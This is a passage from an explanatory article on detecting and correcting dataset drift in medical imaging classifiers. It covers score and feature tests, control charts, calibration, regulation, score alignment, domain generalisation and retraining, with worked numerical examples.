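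*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares this test on scores with an MMD test on features. The researchers created shifts by choosing which existing chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs went into the new set. The test on scores detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. In sets of 250 mammography examinations, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while most tests on features detected at least 80%. The test on scores did much better on changes in prevalence, where the tests on features detected fewer than half.

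Together, the two tests detected nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time when the new set had 1,000 images. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was slightly higher.

A change in scores that monitoring fails to detect can still harm patients. If a new camera pushes the scores of ten diseased patients below the threshold and those of ten healthy patients above it, the clinic misses ten more cases of disease, but the proportion of patients it calls back stays the same and the overall distribution of scores may hardly change.

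### Adding up small deviations

The tests so far compare batches of images. A control chart updates after every image, so it can detect a small but lasting change that no single batch would reveal. One type, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total that starts at zero, rises when the AI flags an image, falls slightly when the AI doesn't, and never goes below zero.

Suppose the AI normally flags 5% of images, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag double. The chart adds 0.64 for each flagged image and subtracts 0.05 for each unflagged one. These amounts are the logarithms of the factors by which each result's probability changes if the odds double. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall by an average of 0.014 per image, so it stays near zero. If the odds double, the AI flags 9.5% of images and the total rises by an average of 0.017 per image. With an alarm limit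 of 3, the alarm comes after roughly 175 images. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach.

A chart designed to detect one size of change can be slow to detect a smaller one. If the recall rate rises from 5% to 6%, the chart's total still tends to fall, and it may not trigger an alarm for a very long time. In a service with 5,000 screens a month, that rise means 50 more women are recalled each month.

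Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such charts on two commercial programs for chest X-rays. They ran stored images from two large NHS trusts through a monitoring platform as if they were arriving in daily use. "Federated" means each trust processed its own images and shared only summaries. The platform calculated the expected rate of each finding from the patient's age and sex, and a separate chart was used to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. It raised four alarms, three for one program and one for the other.

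Any or all of these alarms could be false. The team set each chart's limit so that it had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study, but did not correct for the number of charts. If the two programs reported 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, one for increases and one for decreases in each finding. That many charts would produce four false alarms on average. Nobody checked the alarms against diagnoses.

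The platform also looked for unusual individual images and flagged 78 of 898. According to Luis and colleagues, about 90% of these had quality problems, mostly poor positioning, so the method is useful for finding bad images. The 78 flagged images are not evidence of drift, because the team calculated the cut-off from the same 898 images in a way that would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection.

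Jones and Farrow suggest another way to judge images individually, which is to draw a boundary around the training data and flag any patient outside it. They tested this on simulated measurements of breast cells. The method missed 0.3% of the records they had placed just beyond the normal range when those records were tightly clustered, and 8.5% when they were widely scattered. Each record contained 21 numbers, far fewer than an image, so these miss rates are not a guide to image classifiers.

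### When doctors start to agree with the AI

To detect drift without fresh diagnoses, many hospitals track how often doctors agree with the AI. Luis and colleagues tested whether this agreement is stable. Four readers at each of two trusts accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one trust. At the other, the researchers estimated with a statistical model that it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

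The readers may have learned where the AI is reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study cannot distinguish these explanations without diagnoses. If the readers had stopped checking carefully, a chart of agreement would improve while patient care got worse. At the first trust, the readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the work, while at the second they were junior doctors who did it alongside their clinical duties. This difference is a plausible explanation, but it is not established with only four readers at each trust. No individual reader's chart crossed its alarm limit.

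Both trusts should also have supplied data on images and scores. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team tried to extract the second trust's data too late. Staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, co-wrote the study and reported the loss as a lesson for future users.

### A different scanner or more disease?

When scores rise, the clinic needs to know why. If the disease has become more common, the higher scores are correct, and a simple adjustment will restore calibration. If a new scanner caused the rise, the same adjustment will make calibration worse. Applying it in north-east Scotland would have meant treating the jump in recalls after the software upgrade as a jump in cancers.

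Roschewitz and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two without labels:

1. Compare the scores and the features with the reference set. Stop if neither has changed.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the scores, on the assumption that nothing else has changed.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence shift.
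5. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the scores again to find out whether prevalence changed as well. If the scores differed before the resampling but no longer do, the answer is yes.

Step 2 works because diseased and healthy patients get different scores. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 17% of patients in a reference set where 10% are diseased. If it flags 24% at the new clinic, and diseased patients look the same as before, 20% of the new patients must be diseased, since 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%. The method uses the full scores instead of a count of flags, but the reasoning is the same.

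Now suppose the extra flags came from dust on the lens. Step 2 gives the same wrong estimate of 20%, and step 3 adds diseased patients to the reference set until the scores match. But the dusty pictures still look different from clean pictures of diseased eyes, and step 4 detects that difference. This test was impossible in the earlier example of spotted and clear photographs because the only visible feature was whether a photograph had spots. Real photographs contain more detail, so this method can often succeed.

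With 500 new images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts in 85% of trials and scanner changes in 89%. With 1,000, it identified prevalence shifts in 95% of trials and mixtures of the two in 85%. For mixtures that involved a change in acquisition, accuracy was 100% on retinal photographs but only 77–79% on chest X-rays and mammograms. The retinal set combined three public collections from different countries, one with much better images than the others, so its sources were probably easy to tell apart.

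The method cannot separate acquisition shift from population shift, since new scanners and new kinds of patient both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records of patients' ages and the scanner's name. No method of this type can detect annotation shift, which changes neither the images nor the scores; detecting it requires labels. *WATCH* (2025) describes two monitors that can help with such cases. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the second, which checks only the inputs, does not, the relation between image and label has probably changed.

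### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A hospital would rather know the model's current accuracy than whether something has changed. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but this works only if the model is well calibrated. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, so it needs a correction.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Raw scores of 2 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy" give 88% confidence. Dividing both by 2 reduces it to 73%. Developers choose the constant on labelled images so that average confidence equals accuracy, then use the same constant in the field.

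Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single scaling constant is not enough when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 patients healthy and is right about 95% of them, and labels 100 diseased and is right about 90%. Its accuracy is 94.5%. After scaling, its average confidence might be 96% for the first group and 81% for the second, so its overall average confidence matches its accuracy. At a clinic where it labels 300 of 1,000 patients diseased, and each label is as reliable as before, the accuracy estimated from average confidence would be 91.5%, but the true accuracy would be 93.5%.

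The MOVAL method uses a separate constant for each label and combines several measures of confidence. Accurate probabilities also make it possible to estimate sensitivity. If the network flags 100 patients with an average probability of disease of 80%, about 80 of them should be diseased. If the 900 others have an average probability of 2%, about 18 of them should be diseased too. The estimated sensitivity is then 80 out of 98, or 82%.

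Li and colleagues tested the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks, and report that it cut estimation error on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with the best earlier methods. This reduction is relative, so an error of ten points would fall to about six, which is still too large to detect a decline from 85% to 80%.

All such estimates assume that a correction learned on old images remains valid for new ones. That assumption failed in the experiment on blood cells from four collections, where accuracy fell but confidence did not, so a laboratory relying on average confidence would have missed the drop in accuracy.

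### Does calibration survive a change of place?

How well these estimates work depends on how well the model stays calibrated under shift. To test which models and corrections preserve calibration, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* The shifts were real, and included new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and camera traps in new locations.

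Models adapted from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on data like their training data and on shifted data. Averaging the outputs of several models also improved calibration, particularly if the developers recalibrated each model first. Some recent methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones.

For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated pictures, such as close-ups of textures, to the images used for the correction. This plausibly works because no diagnosis is right for a picture of a brick wall, so the correction learns to reduce confidence when an image looks unfamiliar. Adding these pictures often made calibration worse on familiar images, so a hospital whose images closely resemble the developers' might do better without them. However, the hospital can't be sure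 of that resemblance in advance.

Hospitals still need some diagnoses. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift detection to decide when to collect them if labels are slow or expensive to obtain.

### What makers have to monitor

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order studies of certain devices after sale. Neither rule requires every maker of an image classifier to test for drift. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that recommends a plan for monitoring performance, but its guidance is not binding. A slow loss of sensitivity may never lead to a report, because nobody can tell which missed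 cancers would have been caught with an older camera.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires more. Makers must actively collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. They must also report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and explain in the plan how they will detect one. A control chart would be a natural way to do this.

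The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor the performance of high-risk AI systems, which include many diagnostic classifiers. As of October 2026, this duty does not yet apply to medical devices. Neither EU law specifies a drift test, a sample size or an acceptable rate of false alarms.

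## Tests of remedies: training, correction and retaking the image

After a drift alarm, staff can take a better picture, developers can train or design the classifier differently, and a hospital can correct the scores or retrain the model. These remedies differ in cost and in what they can repair. For example, only a better picture can show a haemorrhage that the sensor did not record the first time.

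### Taking the picture again

Retaking a picture helps if the first attempt failed by chance, for example because the patient blinked or the operator aimed badly. If 20% of first pictures are unusable and every failure is due to chance, a second attempt leaves 4% of patients without a usable picture and a third leaves less than 1%. But if 10% of patients have cataracts or pupils too small for the camera, and only the other failures are due to chance, the share falls to 11% after the second attempt and then stays near 10%. Patients with cataracts or small pupils need drops or a doctor, so the operator has to know why the picture failed.

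Aravind's clinics deal with both causes by trying up to three times to get a usable image and then using dilating drops. The clearest evidence for the drops comes from the American study of EyeArt, in which dilation eliminated most of the ungradable results.

Evidence that feedback improves operators' pictures is weaker. The Indian health team that showed its collectors a live quality indicator reported no figures, and the software in the Danish practices never prompted a retake, so staff had no feedback to learn from. A fair trial would turn on quality warnings in a random subset of clinics and count the patients who get a correct result.

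### Training on more variety

Developers can also prepare the classifier for pictures that differ from their own, most directly by collecting training images from several devices and sites. A quirk of one scanner predicts the diagnosis less well in a mixed collection, so the network is less likely to rely on it. This worked for breast density, where a network trained on three makes of machine did best overall. It can backfire if the disease is much more common at one site, as the pneumonia experiments showed, because the network can then predict the diagnosis from the site itself.

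A cheaper remedy is augmentation, in which developers randomly alter each training picture, for instance in colour or brightness, and keep its label. Suppose healthy retina has a brightness of 120 on the developers' camera and a haemorrhage has 60. A network could learn to classify anything below 90 as blood. On a new camera that records everything 30% darker, healthy retina has a brightness of 84, so the network classifies it as blood. If the developers multiply the brightness of each training picture by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, healthy retina ranges from 72 to 168 and haemorrhages from 36 to 84. No fixed cut-off then separates the two, but a haemorrhage is still half as bright as the tissue around it, so training is more likely to teach the network to use that contrast.

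*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. Augmentation can also remove useful features. For example, if a disease makes the whole retina paler, random changes in brightness will hide the sign needed to detect it.

For tissue slides, developers vary the stain colours in the training images, a method called stain augmentation. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) reports a test in which networks trained on images from four sources classified images from a fifth. Adding stain augmentation to ordinary training improved the results considerably, though the paper limits this conclusion to the one dataset it used.

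Augmentation protects against the changes it imitates, but real cameras and scanners may change images in other ways, as the tests on ImageNet-ES and blood cells showed.

### Methods meant to learn features that hold everywhere

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the images from all sources and minimises the average error. Domain generalisation methods also use the name of each image's source, to find features that should work in a place nobody has collected images from. They do this in several ways:

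- CORAL penalises the network if its features have different averages or correlations in different sources. MMD does the same with the measure of distance that monitoring systems use.
- DANN trains a second network to guess the source from the features, while the first network learns to make that guess impossible.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every source. A metal token that goes with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another would not qualify.
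- Group DRO gives more weight to the sources where the network makes the most errors.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight such methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. They hid one source at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. Every method used the same network design and augmentation, and got 20 random choices of settings. The team repeated the whole experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives accuracy on the hidden sources for six of the nine methods. The team chose the settings using held-out images from the training sources for the first three columns of figures, and using labelled images from the hidden source for the last column.

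| Method | All seven collections | Camera traps | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the hidden source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 46.4% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 49.3% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 48.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

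CORAL beat ordinary training by 0.2 points on average, and most of the other methods did worse. No method gained more than one point, however the team chose the settings.

The coloured digits help to explain why. In this collection, a digit's colour predicts its label, but the link differs between sources. With the right settings, IRM produced a model that largely ignored colour and reached 70.2%. The developers could find those settings only by testing on labelled images from the hidden source, which they would not have for a new hospital. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training sources, where colour still helped, IRM did no better than ordinary training.

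Earlier papers had reported larger gains, probably because they compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best published method had reached 84.5% accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% with ordinary training, and suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain the improvement. They do not claim that the other methods can never help. Their collections contained no medical images, but three special training methods also failed to improve on ordinary training for the tumour slides in *WILDS*.

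Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which ERM++, a more heavily tuned form of ordinary training, beat all recent methods on the same set of tests. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) takes the 2020 result as its starting point. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which uses data from phones' motion sensors, found no method significantly better than ordinary training. ERM++ came closest, with an average gain of 0.8 points, but it did better in only 52.9% of runs.

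In eye disease, by contrast, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and a related method clearly beat ordinary training on photographs from four test sources, and that its new method did better still. The result may be real, since retinal photographs differ from cartoons and sketches. But weak baselines in papers introducing new methods have misled people before, so an independent team should repeat the comparison with equal tuning.

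*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* also proves that pooling is not the best choice when the same image calls for different labels in different sources. Suppose a dark patch is a haemorrhage 90% of the time on camera A and 10% of the time on camera B, and the cameras supply equal numbers of pictures. A classifier given only the patch can be right no more than 50% of the time, but one that is also given the camera's name can be right 90% of the time. Adding the camera's name suits a hospital that runs several known cameras, but it would not help with a camera absent from training.

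Using the source's name also requires someone to have recorded it. According to *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), clinical datasets often lack reliable information of this kind.

### Separating the scanner from the diagnosis

A different design can reduce the work needed to support a new device. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected infrared light to make a three-dimensional scan of the retina. The first stage turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, fluid or an image artefact. The second stage uses only the map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

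The team trained the system's first stage on 877 scans from a Topcon device. People had outlined the tissues in about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The team trained the second stage on 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. The system made the wrong referral decision for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, made the wrong decision for 6.7% and 6.8%.

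The team then tested the system on scans from a second device, made by Heidelberg Engineering, and the error rate was 46.6%. The first stage had labelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina. People outlined tissues on 152 scans from the new device, and the team retrained the first stage on those and the original 877, leaving the second stage unchanged. The system then got four of 116 patients wrong, or 3.4%.

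With only 116 patients, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 9%, but even 9% would be a large improvement. On a third device, made by Zeiss, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 9.8% after retraining with six outlined scans. That test used 61 scans, so the difference is about four patients.

On the original device, the split system was no more accurate than a single network that went straight from scan to referral, and both had an error rate of 5.5%. The advantage of splitting is that people can label scans by outlining tissue in the week the scanner arrives, whereas the team had to look up what later happened to each patient to establish the correct referrals.

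The system uses five copies of its first stage. Their maps differed strongly on scans from the unfamiliar device but agreed about most structures after retraining. A hospital could monitor this disagreement as an early warning, without needing any diagnoses.

The second stage can use only what the map contains, and De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that the map may leave out information needed to diagnose other diseases. Retraining the first stage also does not correct for changes in the patients or in how doctors decide on referrals. These results come from one group of London eye hospitals, so they are good evidence about a change of device but not about a change of country.

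### Mapping new scores onto old ones

If a new scanner shifts the scores but leaves the ranking of patients intact, the hospital can correct the scores and leave the model alone. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues does this in three steps, without diagnoses:

1. Run the AI on a reference set of images from the old scanner and on recent images from the new one. For each set, work out what share of images falls below each score.
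2. Match the scores that have the same share below them, and join the matched points with straight lines.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner into its match on the old one.

Suppose 90% of women score below 0.30 on the old scanner and 95% score below the threshold of 0.40. On the new scanner, 90% score below 0.50 and 95% below 0.60. The conversion changes a new score of 0.60 to 0.40, and a score of 0.55, halfway between the two matched points, to 0.35. The service keeps its threshold and again flags 5% of women. The conversion doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUC stays the same.

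Roschewitz and colleagues tested this with a network that detects breast cancer. They set the threshold on images from Hologic machines in the UK so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. On a machine in Hungary from another maker, IMS Giotto, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1) was 0.295 before alignment and 0.651 after, which corresponds to about 83% for both sensitivity and specificity. The index hardly changed on Siemens machines (0.599 to 0.594) or GE machines (0.644 to 0.640). Alignment still restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on these machines, but the index does not change when one rises by as much as the other falls.

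About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough to restore the balance, and results were stable with 500, which a busy screening service can collect in days. When the team simulated a software update by sharpening the images, alignment based on the previous two weeks' examinations soon restored the balance. Alignment also made the scores easier to interpret, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference images. Moving the threshold by hand, as the London trial of Kelly and colleagues did, restores the recall rate, but a given score still means something different from what it meant before the change.

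Alignment assumes that disease is about as common among the new patients as among the old ones. The classifier in the monitoring example flagged 17% of patients in the reference set and 24% at a new clinic. That increase was correct, because the disease was twice as common there, but alignment would force the share back to 17%. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients, assuming the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

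| New clinic, 200 diseased patients | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Diseased and flagged | 160 | 134 |
| Diseased and missed | 40 | 66 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 36 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

Nothing was wrong at this clinic until somebody applied the correction. The recall rate afterwards would look reassuringly normal.

The danger is smaller when the disease is rare. If a breast-screening AI with 85% sensitivity recalls 5% of women, and the share of women with cancer doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%, sensitivity falls only to 83% by the same calculation. Alignment still worked well in the Hungarian test, where 1.8% of images showed cancer, compared with 2.5% in the reference set.

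When staff know the new prevalence, they can resample the reference set to match it before aligning. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when nobody knows what caused the shift, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can investigate. The mix of machine makers and patient ages also has to match. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports an experiment that calibrated an AI on deliberately unrepresentative women. The wrong mix of machine makers changed the cancer detection rate by between −32% and +33%, and the wrong ages by up to +27%. A lower threshold raises detection but also causes more false alarms.

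Alignment also cannot help if the AI ranks the new images badly, as the Hologic-trained breast-density network did with GE images.

### Adapting to a batch of unlabelled images

Test-time adaptation corrects the features from which the classifier calculates its scores. In its simplest form, the software takes each feature's values across a batch of new images, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. The subtraction removes any constant that a scanner adds to a feature.

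Subtracting the batch average works only if the batch contains the same mix of cases as the training images. Suppose a feature averages 1 for neutrophils and −1 for lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell. Individual cells vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classifier calls everything above 0 a neutrophil. A new scanner adds 0.5 to every value, so the classifier mistakes 16% of lymphocytes for neutrophils. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it removes the scanner's effect. But real blood contains more neutrophils than lymphocytes. In a batch that is 90% neutrophils, the average is 1.3, and subtracting it moves the typical neutrophil down to 0.2. The classifier then gets 34% of neutrophils wrong, up from almost none before the subtraction.

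Sharma and Tapadiva found this failure in their tests of 15 pre-trained models. Adaptation helped when all cell types were equally common, but with a realistic mix it lowered the F1 score by 0.07. A more elaborate method, which also adjusts the model, made performance worse in 10 of 18 combinations of collection and cell mix. A standard correction for changes in prevalence made it worse in all 18, because it is designed for cases where the images themselves have not changed.

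They then tried a version that uses the old classifier to guess each cell's type, averages each guessed type separately and subtracts the midpoint of those averages. In the example, the midpoint is close to 0.5 whatever the mix. This version raised the average F1 score in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 overall, though some individual models got worse. The gain is only about a tenth of what the models had lost by moving to new collections. The method depends on the first guesses being mostly right, and Sharma and Tapadiva recommend batches of more than 32 cells.

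Labels from the new laboratory improved calibration much more. Temperature scaling reduced the 35-point gap between confidence and accuracy to only 32 points when the constant was fitted to the old collection, but to 7 points when it was fitted to labelled cells from the new one.

### Retraining, forgetting and fresh approval

With enough labelled local images, a hospital or the AI's maker can retrain the model. Retraining is the only remedy after deployment that can substantially improve a poor ranking, but it also carries the most risk.

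Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during retraining. Suppose a clinic takes 70% of its pictures with an old camera, where the model is 92% accurate, and 30% with a new one, where it is 80% accurate. Retraining only on pictures from the new camera raises accuracy there to 92% but lowers it to 85% on the old one. Overall accuracy falls from 88.4% to 87.1%, but a test on the new camera alone would show a gain of 12 percentage points. Guan and colleagues warn that the loss can affect rare conditions and particular groups of patients, which a small test set may hardly include.

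Retraining a model on new images can include three precautions: mixing old images into the new training set, limiting how far the model's weights can move, or freezing its most important parts. De Fauw and colleagues used the first and third, keeping the original scans in the training set and leaving the second stage of their model unchanged. A hospital that bought a commercial product usually cannot do the same, because it has neither the maker's training images nor access to the weights.

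Developers can sometimes adapt a model without labelling new images by hand. Ong and colleagues did this with a model that outlines the layers of the retina, which had failed on scans from an older device. The original model labelled those scans, and a second model learned from the labels while the training software randomly distorted the images. In the example they show, the second model traces the layers accurately. If the original model's mistakes are scattered, the second may average them out. But if the original always mistakes the same kind of shadow for fluid, the second will probably learn to do so too.

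A retrained medical device may also need new approval. Roschewitz and colleagues note that regulators require strict control of changes to a device after its release, including automatic score alignment. Makers can agree with the regulator beforehand on a protocol that sets out what they may change and how people will oversee the changes.

A laboratory has to check even an approved test under local conditions before using it on patients, as Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) explain in *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*. Their own tool for finding the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* entered trial use at Geneva University Hospitals in April 2024 and completed clinical validation in March 2025. The guide lists ten roles in such a project, from the researcher who writes the algorithm to the outside accreditors, and provides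 a form for assessing the risks of major changes. A small clinic would struggle to repeat even part of this after every camera update. Yet *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the software version and its calibration can both change within a single screening contract.

Leaving the model unchanged also has drawbacks. Ong and colleagues cite a study in which a model that learned continually generalised better than one retrained at intervals, and both did better than the original locked model. But if a model changes every week, last year's validation tested a version that is no longer in use.

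### Do foundation models make these steps unnecessary?

Foundation models are trained on far more varied images than a single hospital could collect, so they may need no further correction. The blood-cell experiment partly supports this. Sharma and Tapadiva also trained a small network from scratch on the same cells. On the Munich collection, its F1 score was 0.255, while the 15 pre-trained models averaged 0.555. On the collection taken partly with a smartphone, the small network scored 0.096 and the pre-trained models averaged 0.347. On the third collection, however, the small network scored 0.584, higher than ten of the 15.

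Pre-training therefore helped in two of the three collections, but an F1 score of 0.555 is far too low for a laboratory to rely on. The pre-training data for three of the models, the DinoBloom family, even included images from all three new collections.

Results in mammography are similar. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a 2026 comparison of five network designs on images from four countries, reports that AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when models were applied to a new population. At 95% specificity, sensitivity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Others had reported that a foundation model outperformed competing networks, but this advantage could reverse when those networks were fine-tuned as carefully, much as the advantage of domain generalisation methods had disappeared. Pre-training on mammograms still helped in some subgroups.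 The paper concludes that recalibration on local images is "not optional" when a model is used outside its training population.

Foundation models are a better starting point, and in tests on eight imaging tasks they were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. They may reduce the number of local images a hospital needs for retraining, but the hospital still has to check the model on local images.

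### Choosing a remedy

A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can waste months. *The silent trial* describes a model that detected blocked kidneys in children's ultrasound images and did much worse when researchers ran it on new patients. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of them had the blockage on the right side, and their images looked different even after identical processing. The team first added each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs. AUC improved only slightly and the other measures not at all, so differences in age and side probably weren't the main cause of the drop.

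The table lists the remedy to try first for each kind of drift. It also includes a change in prevalence, which is easy to mistake for one of the three drifts.

| What has changed | Remedy to try first | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: scores have shifted, ranking is intact | Align the scores or reset the threshold | A few hundred unlabelled examinations from the new device | The patients or the prevalence changed too |
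| Hardware: ranking has got worse | Retrain, if possible only the stage that reads the image | Labelled images from the new device, and the old training images | The new images lack the necessary detail |
| Environment: poor light or a dirty lens | Fix the room, clean the lens and retake the picture | Staff who know why the picture failed | The cause is in the patient, such as a cataract |
| Environment: new backgrounds, places or seasons | Train on images from more places, with augmentation | Varied images with a similar mix of diagnoses in each place | The augmentation does not resemble the real change |
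| People: how they take pictures | Train operators, give drops and retake poor pictures | Records of who took each picture and how many failed | The quality check accepts bad pictures |
| People: which images they keep | Collect the kinds of image that staff left out | Knowledge of how staff chose the images | Nobody recorded the discarded cases |
| People: how they label | Agree on a definition, relabel and then retrain | Skilled graders who cannot see the AI's answer | The new labels repeat the old mistakes |
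| Prevalence | Adjust the probabilities with Bayes' rule | The new prevalence | The images have changed as well |
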